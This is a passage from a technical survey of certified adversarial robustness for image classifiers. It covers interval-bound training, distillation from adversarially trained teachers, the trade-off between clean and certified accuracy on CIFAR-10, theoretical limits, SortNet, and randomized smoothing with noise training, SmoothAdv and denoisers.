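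De Palma and colleagues found that approximating the worst-case loss more closely in training doesn't reliably lead to better networks. They held out a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR with five values of α at each radius. The exact worst-case loss can't feasibly be computed for CNN7, so they used the loss from running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin. They then chose α once to match the training loss to this branch-and-bound loss as closely as possible, and once to minimize the sum of the clean loss and the branch-and-bound loss.

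At 2/255, the α with the best match (0.003 in the table above) was too low for all three methods, since the other choice gave a higher sum of clean and certified accuracy on the test set. The best networks at 2/255 came from training losses that overestimated the worst loss, while the best at 8/255 came from losses below the branch-and-bound estimate. The 8/255 result is harder to interpret because a short branch-and-bound run may itself overestimate the worst loss by a lot.

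Some of the best networks at 2/255 were trained with attacks that can leave the 2/255 box. De Palma and colleagues computed the interval bounds at 2/255 but ran the training attack at 4.2/255, so the attack's loss can exceed the highest loss possible within the 2/255 box. Their version of SABR also used the larger radius, so its small box may lie well outside the 2/255 box. It still reached 79.69% clean and 63.33% certified accuracy, both higher than in the original SABR result. SABR's success therefore can't depend on its small box containing the worst permitted input.

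The attack is still important. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attack point with the unmodified image in CC-IBP and raised α to compensate, certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from 63.78% to 38.80%. At 8/255, where the loss weights the bound more heavily, it fell only from 35.27% to 33.21%.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 use knowledge distillation, in which a student network trains to reproduce a teacher network's outputs or internal activations. Both use an adversarially trained teacher, in the hope that a certified student can learn some of what makes the teacher more accurate.

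CC-Dist, from De Palma, adds a second term to the CC-IBP loss. It compares the student's features, which are the activations just before the last layer, with the teacher's features on the unmodified image. For each feature, the method mixes the student's value at the attack point with its interval bounds, using the same α as CC-IBP:

low = (1 − α) · value at the attack point + α · lower bound

high = (1 − α) · value at the attack point + α · upper bound

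The penalty for each feature is the squared distance from the teacher's value to either low or high, whichever is further away, and the loss sums these penalties over all features. Suppose that for one feature the teacher's value is 2, the student's value under attack is 1.8, and the interval runs from 0 to 10. With α = 0.01, low is 1.78 and high is 1.88, so the penalty is about 0.05 and comes mostly from the attack. With α = 0.5, low is 0.9 and high is 5.9, so the penalty is about 15 and comes mostly from the loose upper bound.

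De Palma trained each network six times. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist averaged 81.59% clean and 64.43% certified accuracy, while CC-IBP without a teacher averaged 79.83% and 63.51%. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for either measure. At 8/255, adding the teacher raised clean accuracy from 54.13% to 55.18%, but the change in certified accuracy, from 34.89% to 35.05%, was well within the error range.

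At 2/255, the same idea raised the average clean accuracy of both SABR and MTL-IBP by almost two points and their certified accuracy by almost one, but it gave no clear improvement for either method at 8/255. De Palma points out that student and teacher are more alike at the smaller radius, where α is low and both networks learn mainly from attacks. The teacher also has to be robust, since students performed worse when their teachers had standard training.

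AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, copies the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features, and keeps the teacher out of the interval bounds altogether:

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image, student on the attacked image) + α · interval loss

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The loss uses it as TRADES does, except that the target is the teacher's output on the clean image instead of the network's own.

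Melis and colleagues show that the first term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. For each class, the gradient with respect to the student's score is the student's probability minus the target. Suppose the student gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 under attack. Training raises that class's score if the target is the usual label of 1, but lowers it if the target is a teacher probability of 0.8. The student therefore doesn't have to become more confident than the teacher, although the interval term still rewards larger margins.

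On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower than De Palma's average for CC-Dist, and its certified accuracy was 0.65 points higher.

Melis and colleagues report a much larger advantage, up to 5.40 points of certified accuracy, when they train both kinds of distillation themselves in a common set-up. At 2/255, their run of CC-Dist certified only 59.80%, more than four points below De Palma's average. This is also below the 63.51% that De Palma measured for CC-IBP without a teacher, so the two papers' results conflict on whether copying features helps or harms.

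The rerun used a different teacher, and Melis and colleagues may not have tuned CC-Dist as thoroughly as their own method. In De Palma's experiments, increasing the weight on the distillation term improved certified accuracy up to a point and then reduced it, so tuning can matter. His result also varied little across six repetitions. The rerun is therefore stronger evidence that CC-Dist is sensitive to its set-up than that copying probabilities improves results by five points over copying features.

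### Single-step attacks and empirical robustness

Adversarial training with a single-step attack takes little compute but can suddenly fail partway through. The network learns to withstand the single step but loses its resistance to stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The difference in resistance can be extreme. Mądry and colleagues tested an FGSM-trained network that withstood FGSM but not PGD.

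De Palma and colleagues used a single-step attack for most of their networks and did not see them lose their resistance to stronger attacks. Their step was ten times the radius, which pushes pixels to the edge of their range, although earlier work had recommended 1.25 times the radius to avoid the problem. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CC-IBP certified 35.27% of images with the large step and 34.77% with the smaller one. A network that had lost its resistance to stronger attacks could not reach a certified accuracy of 35%, because a certificate covers every attack within the radius.

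They suggest that the interval bounds prevented the failure by restricting the network. This is plausible, but their comparison of step sizes has no run without the bounds, so it doesn't test the explanation directly.

When the loss includes bounds, a stronger training attack helps little. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, using eight attack steps instead of one raised CC-IBP's certified accuracy from 62.94% to 63.78% and its training time from 3 hours to 5. At 8/255, the single-step version was slightly better. On MNIST at 0.3, TAPS certified 93.36% of images with one attack step and 93.62% with twenty.

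On CIFAR-10, these networks are less accurate under attack than networks trained with multi-step adversarial training. In De Palma's experiments, CC-IBP averaged 69.03% under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 36.06% at 8/255, about four and six points below his teacher networks, which were adversarially trained with a ten-step attack. On MNIST at 0.3, however, every certified method in CTBENCH was more accurate under attack than PGD training.

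De Palma chose these weights for certified accuracy, and a lower weight on the bounds would probably narrow the gap on CIFAR-10. Müller and colleagues found that accuracy under attack kept rising as they reduced λ, even after certified accuracy had begun to fall.

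## What certified accuracy costs in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10

With standard training, the CNN7 network in CTBENCH classifies 91.27% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Training with MTL-IBP, which averages an attack's loss and the interval loss, lowers this by 12 percentage points at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and by 37 at 8/255. Little more than half as many images are certified at 8/255 as at 2/255.

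Adversarial training also makes networks robust but uses no provable bounds, so it helps show how much of this drop in clean accuracy occurs without them. EDAC, the better of the two adversarial methods in CTBENCH, loses 2 points at 2/255 and 12 at 8/255. MTL-IBP loses another 10 and 25 points, respectively. Most of the drop at both radii therefore appears only when the training loss includes bounds.

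These figures describe one network per method and radius. Researchers can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy by changing a method's settings, and they tune for different goals. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy alone, while De Palma and colleagues tuned for the sum of clean and certified accuracy. A method can therefore look worse than another only because its designers chose a different balance.

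### Mapping the whole trade-off

Kaulen and colleagues compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP by their Pareto fronts for clean and certified accuracy. A network is on the front if no other network from the search is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They searched for each method's front by tuning all its settings together, including the learning rate, the ℓ1 penalty, the length of the warm-up on clean images, the training radius, the strength of the training attack and the weights in the loss.

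A Bayesian optimiser chose which settings to try, using two statistical models that predicted clean and certified accuracy from the settings. It updated both models after every training run, then tried the settings predicted to push the front outwards the most. Each search trained 100 networks, and Kaulen and colleagues combined three searches with different random seeds. They also set minimum accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified at 2/255, to avoid spending training runs on networks close to pure adversarial training.

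The search scored networks with interval bounds and linear relaxations because running branch and bound on every candidate would have taken too long. Kaulen and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN on a selection of networks from each front, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The search scores ranked the networks on each front in nearly the same order as α,β-CROWN at 8/255. They were less reliable at 2/255, where the rank correlation for MTL-IBP was only 0.33, so the search may have missed some good networks.

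The table compares CTBENCH's networks with the ones that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their fronts to set against them.

| Radius | Method | CTBENCH clean | CTBENCH certified | Search clean | Search certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
| | SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 80.15 | 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 79.87 | 64.54 |
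| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51 | 35.28 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25 | 32.59 | 52.47 | 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.71 | 35.34 | 56.06 | 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28 | 35.41 | 54.18 | 35.27 |

At 2/255, better tuning helped every method. CROWN-IBP, which predates SABR and MTL-IBP, gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and four of certified accuracy. Another SABR network from the search reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, about level with De Palma's distilled networks, without using a teacher. Its certified accuracy is 0.3 points lower than that of CTBENCH's MTL-IBP network, but it reduces the loss in clean accuracy at this radius from 12 points to 9, so about a quarter of the apparent loss was due to tuning.

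Certified accuracy at 8/255 has barely improved. Gowal and colleagues' IBP network certified 32.04% of images in 2018, and eight years of work on this method have added about three points. Of the four searched networks in the table, plain IBP has the highest certified accuracy, but its lead over MTL-IBP is far smaller than the variation between training runs. Kaulen and colleagues conclude from the full fronts that IBP and CROWN-IBP are best for high clean accuracy at this radius, and SABR and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. In the table, SABR instead has the highest clean accuracy, but the differences are too small to settle the order.

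IBP improved mainly because the search put more weight on clean images. Gowal and colleagues' original recipe included a clean loss, which later papers dropped as unnecessary.

All of these figures are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is usual. Picking the best of 300 networks by their test results favours lucky ones. When they retrained the networks on each front with three seeds, some that had seemed optimal fell behind others. They also repeated the whole search, tuning on a fifth of the training images and using the test images only for the final evaluation. At 2/255, every front from this search was strictly worse than the one tuned on the test images, and at 8/255 nearly every one was. Kaulen and colleagues call the overstatement substantial but show its size only in plots. If the final networks were trained without the held-out fifth, some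 of the difference may be due to having fewer training images.

More verification time would hardly change the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the CIFAR-10 Pareto fronts unchanged.

### Does robustness itself cost accuracy?

Some loss of clean accuracy might be unavoidable for any robust classifier, however good its training. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that it is unavoidable in a simple artificial setting. Each input belongs to class +1 or −1. Its first feature usually equals the class label but has a small probability of having the opposite sign. Each of the many other features is weakly correlated with the label, because it is drawn from a normal distribution with mean r for one class and −r for the other.

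Suppose the first feature is wrong 5% of the time, and there are 900 weak features with r = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is little better than a coin toss. But the average of all 900 has a standard deviation of only 1/30, so its mean of 0.1 is three standard deviations from zero, and its sign gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can shift this average from 0.1 to −0.1, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. The same attacker can't change the sign of the first feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

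No classifier can be highly accurate on both clean and attacked inputs from this distribution. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate on clean inputs. The first feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of those. If an attacker shifts the weak features of a class −1 input whose first feature is correct, the input becomes indistinguishable from a clean class +1 input whose first feature is wrong. The classifier labels at least four fifths of such inputs +1, so the attack succeeds on at least four fifths of the inputs whose first feature is correct, and accuracy under attack is at most 19%. More training data can't help, because the argument applies to every classifier.

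The size of the loss depends on the numbers chosen for the example. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a variant in which the best possible classifier has 94.4% accuracy and a robust one has 88.0%. Neither example measures the loss on photographs.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued that real images don't have the overlapping classes that such a trade-off requires. They measured the distance between each CIFAR-10 training image and the nearest one from another class. The smallest distance was 0.212, so any two training images from different classes differ by at least 54 brightness steps in at least one pixel value. The smallest distance between test and training images from different classes was 0.220. Boxes around two training images from different classes wouldn't touch until their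 radius reached 0.106, or 27/255.

Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever classes are this far apart. The classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.212 from every other. A perturbation of 8/255, or about 0.031, can change each distance by at most that amount. The perturbed image is therefore at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from every other, so the classifier still picks the correct class.

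The proof uses the distance to every image a class could contain, including images outside the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only the images in the datasets, so their result doesn't guarantee a classifier that is accurate and robust on new images. This gap is serious because samples from the artificial setting would pass the same test. With 900 weak features, two inputs from different classes almost always differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 15 times the attacker's radius. On CIFAR-10 the ratio is only about 7. Sampled inputs can therefore be widely separated even when the trade-off is unavoidable.

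Human vision is better evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists, since a change of 8/255 rarely alters what a person sees in a photograph. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this point but notes that a classifier can exist without being learnable. In its "No Free Robustness" theorem, the last coordinate of each input has the same sign as the label, so a linear classifier can be 100% accurate using that coordinate alone. The other coordinates also determine the label, through an unknown rule that can assign either label to each corner of a hypercube. If an attacker can change the last coordinate's sign, a robust classifier has to learn this rule. With 30 other coordinates, the hypercube has over a billion corners, and the training set gives labels only for the corners it contains.

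Yang and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the problem lies in how the networks learn. Networks trained with adversarial training or TRADES were much more accurate on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and improved its accuracy on both clean and attacked test images.

### A limit from uncertain labels

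Zhang and Sun (2024) argue in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* that part of the loss comes from the images. A photograph that looks like a cat may show the back of a dog, and no classifier can be sure which label is right. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve given such uncertainty.

Requiring robustness can raise this minimum. Suppose inputs lie evenly along a line from 0 to 2, with one class below 1 and the other above it. A classifier with its boundary at 1 makes no mistakes. But with a radius of 0.1, every input between 0.9 and 1.1 has a box that crosses the boundary, so at least 10% of inputs can't be classified robustly. Zhang and Sun treat the general case by spreading each input's probability evenly over its box, which makes neighbouring classes overlap more. They then calculate the minimum error that any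 classifier must have because of this overlap.

One calculation puts the upper limit on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 67.49%. This is presumably for a radius of 2/255, since the published results it is compared with, 53.89% and 62.84%, are both for that radius. If the limit is correct, Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT network, with 65.08%, is within 2.5 points of the best result any method could achieve.

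The limit's accuracy depends on how accurately the label distribution is estimated. Nobody knows the true probability that a given image shows a cat, so it has to be estimated from a finite dataset. If every image had one definite label and the classes were as far apart as Yang and colleagues measured, the boxes would never cross a boundary and the limit would be 100%.

Results under attack also make the figure hard to believe. Zhang and Sun derive the limit without assuming a particular classifier, so it should apply to true robust accuracy as well as certified accuracy. Yet the EDAC network withstands AutoAttack on 72.42% of images at 2/255. The best network in CodeSOTA's list of RobustBench results reaches 71.1% at 8/255, where the limit should be lower, because Zhang and Sun find that it falls as the radius grows. If the limit is correct, AutoAttack misses adversarial examples for about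 5% of all images on the first network and at least 4% on the second. That is possible, because no verifier has decided most of these images, but it would mean AutoAttack is much weaker than researchers believe.

Adversarial training gives a rough idea of how much clean accuracy a network can lose from robustness alone. At 2/255, EDAC loses only 2 of the 12 points, and its network withstands attacks on more images than any certified network in CTBENCH. Unless AutoAttack badly overestimates EDAC's robustness, the robustness of certified networks explains at most 2 points of their loss. At 8/255, the corresponding loss is 12 of the 37 points, partly because of the network's size. Mądry and colleagues' wide residual network lost only about 8 points to adversarial training at this radius.

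### How much the interval bounds cost

Melis and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of the bounds in their distillation experiments. They trained CNN7 students, with and without an interval loss, to copy an adversarially trained teacher's output probabilities on attacked images.

| Radius | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 |
| | Student without interval loss | 88.64 | 73.62 |
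| | Student with interval loss | 79.21 | 68.39 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.95 | 42.48 |
| | Student without interval loss | 77.08 | 41.64 |
| | Student with interval loss | 53.69 | 36.69 |

Students trained without the interval loss nearly match their teachers. Adding it lowers clean accuracy by 9 points at 2/255 and 23 at 8/255, and accuracy under attack by about 5 points at both radii. The comparison at 8/255 is less exact because the certified student had a different teacher, whose clean accuracy was 73.55%, 20 points above the student's. The interval loss accounts for about three quarters of the total drop in clean accuracy from standard training at 2/255, and between a half and two thirds at 8/255.

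One possible reason is that training on loose bounds restricts the network more than is needed to prove robustness. Mao and colleagues tested this using propagation tightness, which is high only in strongly constrained networks whose interval bounds are nearly exact. At the smaller radii, 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy. The best networks had a tightness close to 0, so they were certified with very little of the constraint that IBP imposes.

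At the larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, the relationship between tightness and certified accuracy was unclear. Networks with similar tightness had quite different certified accuracies, and the best network wasn't always the least tight. All the networks were much tighter than at the smaller radii. This fits De Palma and colleagues' finding that branch and bound can make up for loose intervals at 2/255 but adds little at 8/255. Mao and colleagues compared only a handful of methods, which differ in more than their tightness, so the correlation doesn't prove that the constraint causes the loss.

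Comparing IBP with SABR gives a sense of how much of the loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. At 2/255, CTBENCH's IBP network is 24 points below standard training in clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues' SABR network with the highest clean accuracy recovers 14 of those points, and its certified accuracy is 8 points higher than the IBP network's. At 8/255, the IBP network is 43 points below standard training. SABR recovers fewer than 8 of those points, and its certified accuracy is one point lower than the IBP network's.

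Interval training also switches neurons off, and Mao and colleagues measured how many stay active on clean images. On MNIST, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active at a radius of 0.3 than at 0.1, but plain IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more neurons active at the larger radius than at the smaller one, but no certified method did. A network with few active neurons has less capacity to tell classes apart, which may partly explain the heavy loss of clean accuracy at 8/255. Inactive neurons aren't always harmful, though. On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP and had higher clean and certified accuracy.

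The certified methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, all six methods in CTBENCH certified 9,180 of the 10,000 test images, and none certified 452. If the failures were independent, at least one method would certify practically every image. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and suggest that some images are intrinsically hard. That would support the idea that some of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the data. However, all six methods train on interval bounds, and this shared constraint may be why they fail on the same images.

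### What an interval-certified network can represent

A network can, in principle, have tight interval bounds and still be an accurate classifier. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019), Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose interval bounds on every box are within that tolerance of the function's true range on that box.

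The theorem applies to Yang and colleagues' distance-based classifier because distances are continuous. Within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 training image, the distance to the correct class is at most 0.031 and the distance to any other class is at least 0.181. A network whose interval bounds were accurate to within 0.07 would keep these ranges separate, so interval bounds alone would certify every training image. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a network would be small enough to run, that gradient descent could find it, or that it would classify new images correctly.

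Two years later, the same three researchers proved two limits on interval analysis in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. One is that, for any radius below 1, there is a set of points 2 apart that no network with a single hidden layer can classify with an interval proof of robustness at every point. As in the two-neuron margin, interval widths add up where the slopes of neurons in one layer cancel, so a function that has to rise and fall many times has very wide bounds.

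The other limit applies to networks of any depth. For every network that classifies just three points, there is a true statement about those points that interval analysis can't prove. This is consistent with the approximation theorem, which guarantees a network for a tolerance fixed in advance, because the unprovable statement can need a smaller tolerance.

Neither limit explains the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. CNN7 has several hidden layers, and certified accuracy concerns one fixed radius around each image, not every true statement about the network. The final proofs also use branch and bound, so a network doesn't need tight interval bounds to be certified. A network of CNN7's size might still be unable to combine high clean accuracy with easy verification, but these theorems don't quantify this.

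### An architecture with built-in certificates

SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, doesn't use ReLUs or interval training. It is a 1-Lipschitz network, meaning that its outputs can't change by more than its inputs do. A simple neuron with this property computes a distance:

output = max over i of |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b

If no input changes by more than ε, then no term |xᵢ − wᵢ| changes by more than ε, and neither does the largest of them. The same holds for every later layer, so no class score changes by more than ε. In the worst case, the correct score falls by ε and a rival's rises by ε. The image is therefore certified if the correct score on the clean image exceeds every rival's by more than 2ε, which is about 0.063 for ε = 8/255. Checking this takes one run of the network.

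At radius 8/255, SortNet has 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy. The best certified accuracy for a ReLU network in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 35.84%, for AD-CERT, whose clean accuracy is also about a point lower than SortNet's. A better verifier couldn't close this gap, because AutoAttack already finds adversarial examples that limit the AD-CERT network to 36.69%. None of the certified networks in CTBENCH withstands attack on more than 36.11% of images. The ReLU results at this radius are therefore limited by the trained networks themselves, and 35% or 36% is not a ceiling for all networks, since SortNet exceeds it.

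At 8/255, SortNet certifies 40.39% of images, almost as many as the 42.48% that the EDAC network classifies correctly under attack, but its clean accuracy is 24 points lower. The loss of clean accuracy at this radius therefore isn't specific to interval training.

At 2/255, SortNet has 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy, close to plain IBP and far below AD-CERT on both measures. Its architecture limits how fast the outputs can change at every input, whatever the radius. Methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP can relax their constraint at a small radius and rely more on branch and bound.

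Other 1-Lipschitz networks mostly certify robustness to a different kind of perturbation than SortNet does. For example, the AOL and CPL layers in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* rescale their weights to limit changes in Euclidean length. Their certificates, like SDP-CROWN's, therefore aren't comparable with SortNet's, which limit the change to each pixel.

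## Randomized smoothing of standard and adversarially trained networks

The verifiers described so far work through a network's layers and become too imprecise or too slow as the network grows. Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on the layers, so it works with networks of any size or design. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and counts the predictions for each class. The resulting certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which outputs the class predicted most often over the noisy copies, and not to the original network.

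### A radius from a majority vote

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call the original network the base classifier. They add independent random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the base classifier is most likely to give for such a noisy copy. If that class has a probability p above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

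R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

With noise of 0.25 and a 90% majority, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. On CIFAR-10, dividing by √3072 (about 55.4) converts this to a per-pixel radius of 0.0058, or about 1.5/255. Certifying the standard radius of 2/255 would require a majority of about 96%.

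Cohen and colleagues prove the formula by finding the base classifier that loses votes fastest as the image moves. Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the perturbation. With a 90% majority, this boundary is 0.32 from the image. If an attacker moves the image 0.2 towards the boundary, the remaining distance is 0.12, or 0.48 standard deviations of the noise, and the majority falls to 68%. If the attacker moves it the full 0.32, the majority falls to 50%. No other base classifier with a 90% majority can lose votes faster, so the radius is valid for all of them.

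The vote alone can't justify a larger radius, because a smoothed classifier's output does change just beyond R when the base classifier has a flat boundary. For another classifier, the true radius may be far larger. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the base classifier outputs "no" in an interval centered on zero and "yes" everywhere else. If the interval contains 45% of the noisy samples when the input is 0, "yes" has a 55% majority there and a certified radius of only 0.13. But moving the input in either direction reduces the share of noisy samples in the interval, so the smoothed classifier outputs "yes" everywhere and its true radius is unlimited.

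### Confidence and sampling cost

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They classify 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the majority class, then classify 100,000 new copies and count how many fall in that class. From this count they calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence, and they certify the prediction only if the bound is above one half. If 90,000 copies fall in the class, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.316, slightly less than the 0.320 for p = 0.9.

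Unlike a sound deterministic verifier, randomized smoothing can issue a false certificate, with up to a 0.1% chance for each image that isn't robust at the certified radius. In an ImageNet experiment, Cohen and colleagues found that correcting for such errors made a negligible difference to certified accuracy.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on one graphics processor, or about 42 hours for the whole test set. Predicting without certifying also requires a vote, but over fewer noisy copies of the image. On ImageNet, a vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

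The number of copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all 100,000 receive the same label, the lower bound on p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 0.95 at a noise level of 0.25. This makes the method impractical for MNIST at the per-pixel radius of 0.3. A Euclidean certificate would need a radius of √784 × 0.3 = 8.4 to cover all perturbations of that size, so σ would have to be at least 2.2, more than twice the difference between black and white.

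### A standard network under noise

The formula works for any base classifier, but a correct certificate requires the base classifier to classify noisy images correctly. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a typical Euclidean length of 13.9, about 43 times the radius of 0.32 in the example. Cohen and colleagues point out that a network with standard training was not trained on such images and may misclassify them.

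In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied randomized smoothing to a 110-layer residual network trained in the standard way. They certified 7% of CIFAR-10 images at a Euclidean radius of 0.25, 3% at 0.5 and none at 0.75 or above. The smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images was between 9% and 16%, depending on the noise level, compared with 10% for random guessing.

The smoothed standard network gives wrong answers, so a better verifier couldn't improve its results, whereas most images for the adversarially trained CNN7 are undecided. The smoothed results also don't measure how robust the standard network is without smoothing.

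Standard networks fail in the same way with noise designed for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all pixel values. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for an early method that uses Laplace noise. With standard training, certified accuracy is 10.6% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 7.1% at 3.0. With training on noisy images, it is 55.7% and 6.4% at the same radii. We would expect a nearly constant figure close to 10% from a classifier that gives almost every image the same answer.

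### Adversarially trained base networks

Adversarial training prepares a network for small, deliberate changes instead of large random ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the training perturbations have a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, about an eighth of the typical length of noise at σ = 0.25.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, come closest to measuring how adversarial training affects smoothing. They trained base networks with a two-step PGD attack, with or without noise added to the attacked images, and then smoothed the networks. Both versions had noticeably lower certified accuracy than networks trained with attacks on the smoothed classifier. They reported these results only as plotted curves, and their training attacks limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel.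 Certified accuracies for smoothed networks trained by Madry's per-pixel method or TRADES are hard to find, so it is unclear how well smoothing would work on them.

### Training on noise

The simplest remedy is to add noise to the training images. Cohen and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network at each of four noise levels and used the same noise level in the smoothing vote. The table shows certified accuracy at each Euclidean radius, as a percentage of the CIFAR-10 test set.

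| Noise (σ) | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

Raising the noise from 0.12 to 1.00 lowers clean accuracy by 36 points. The zeros appear because the certified radius cannot exceed 3.8σ, which is 0.46 for the first row and 0.95 for the second. Certifying larger radii therefore requires more noise, even though more noise lowers certified accuracy at small radii.

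The training noise also needs to match the noise in the vote. When Cohen and colleagues kept the vote's noise at 0.50 but trained with a different noise level, certified accuracy fell. Too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

### Attacking the vote during training

In 2019, Salman and colleagues proposed SmoothAdv, which applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. At each step, it uses PGD to find a perturbation that lowers the correct class's average probability over several noisy copies of the image. It then adds the noise to the perturbed image and trains the base network on the result.

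Averaging the probabilities is different from averaging the losses. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.1 on another. Lowering the second probability to 0.01 raises the average loss from 1.20 to 2.36, but the average probability falls only from 0.5 to 0.455. An attack on the average loss can therefore raise it substantially through copies that the network already misclassifies, which barely affects the vote. Cohen and colleagues had tried that kind of attack and found it ineffective.

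With one noisy copy per step, SmoothAdv was a weaker attack than ordinary PGD on the base network. It grew stronger with more copies, up to about 128. Training used at most eight because each copy needs its own pass through the network.

The certified accuracy of SmoothAdv networks was higher than the accuracy of Cohen's networks under attack. SmoothAdv therefore made the classifiers more robust, not just easier to certify.

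### A denoiser in front of an unchanged network

Denoised smoothing places a second network in front of the unchanged standard network to remove the noise. Together, the two networks form the base classifier, so the formula for the certified radius still applies. The denoiser only has to remove random noise, not an attacker's perturbation.

In their 2020 paper, Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser with two main losses. One measures how closely the denoised image matches the original, and the other measures how well the classifier's prediction on the denoised image matches its prediction on the original. The second loss gave better results on CIFAR-10. It requires gradients from the classifier, so when Salman and colleagues could only query the classifier, they trained the denoiser on substitute networks.

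The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, at each Euclidean radius. All base classifiers are 110-layer residual networks, and each figure is for the best settings at that radius.

| Base classifier | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| + denoiser, trained on substitutes | 45 | 20 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
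| + denoiser, trained on the classifier | 56 | 41 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 13 |
| Noise training | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| SmoothAdv | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 | 33 | 29 |
| SmoothAdv with extra images | 81 | 63 | 52 | 37 | 33 | 29 |

A denoiser trained on the classifier recovers most of the benefit of noise training. Clean accuracy still falls, from 72% for the classifier with the best certified accuracy at radius 0.25 to 44% for the one with the best at radius 1.5. With a denoiser trained on substitute classifiers, clean accuracy is only 16% to 21% at radii of 0.75 and above, so the certified accuracies there are little better than a classifier would get by giving every image the same answer.

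The extra images in the last row are a downsampled version of ImageNet, used for pre-training, and 500,000 unlabelled photographs. They help mainly at small radii.

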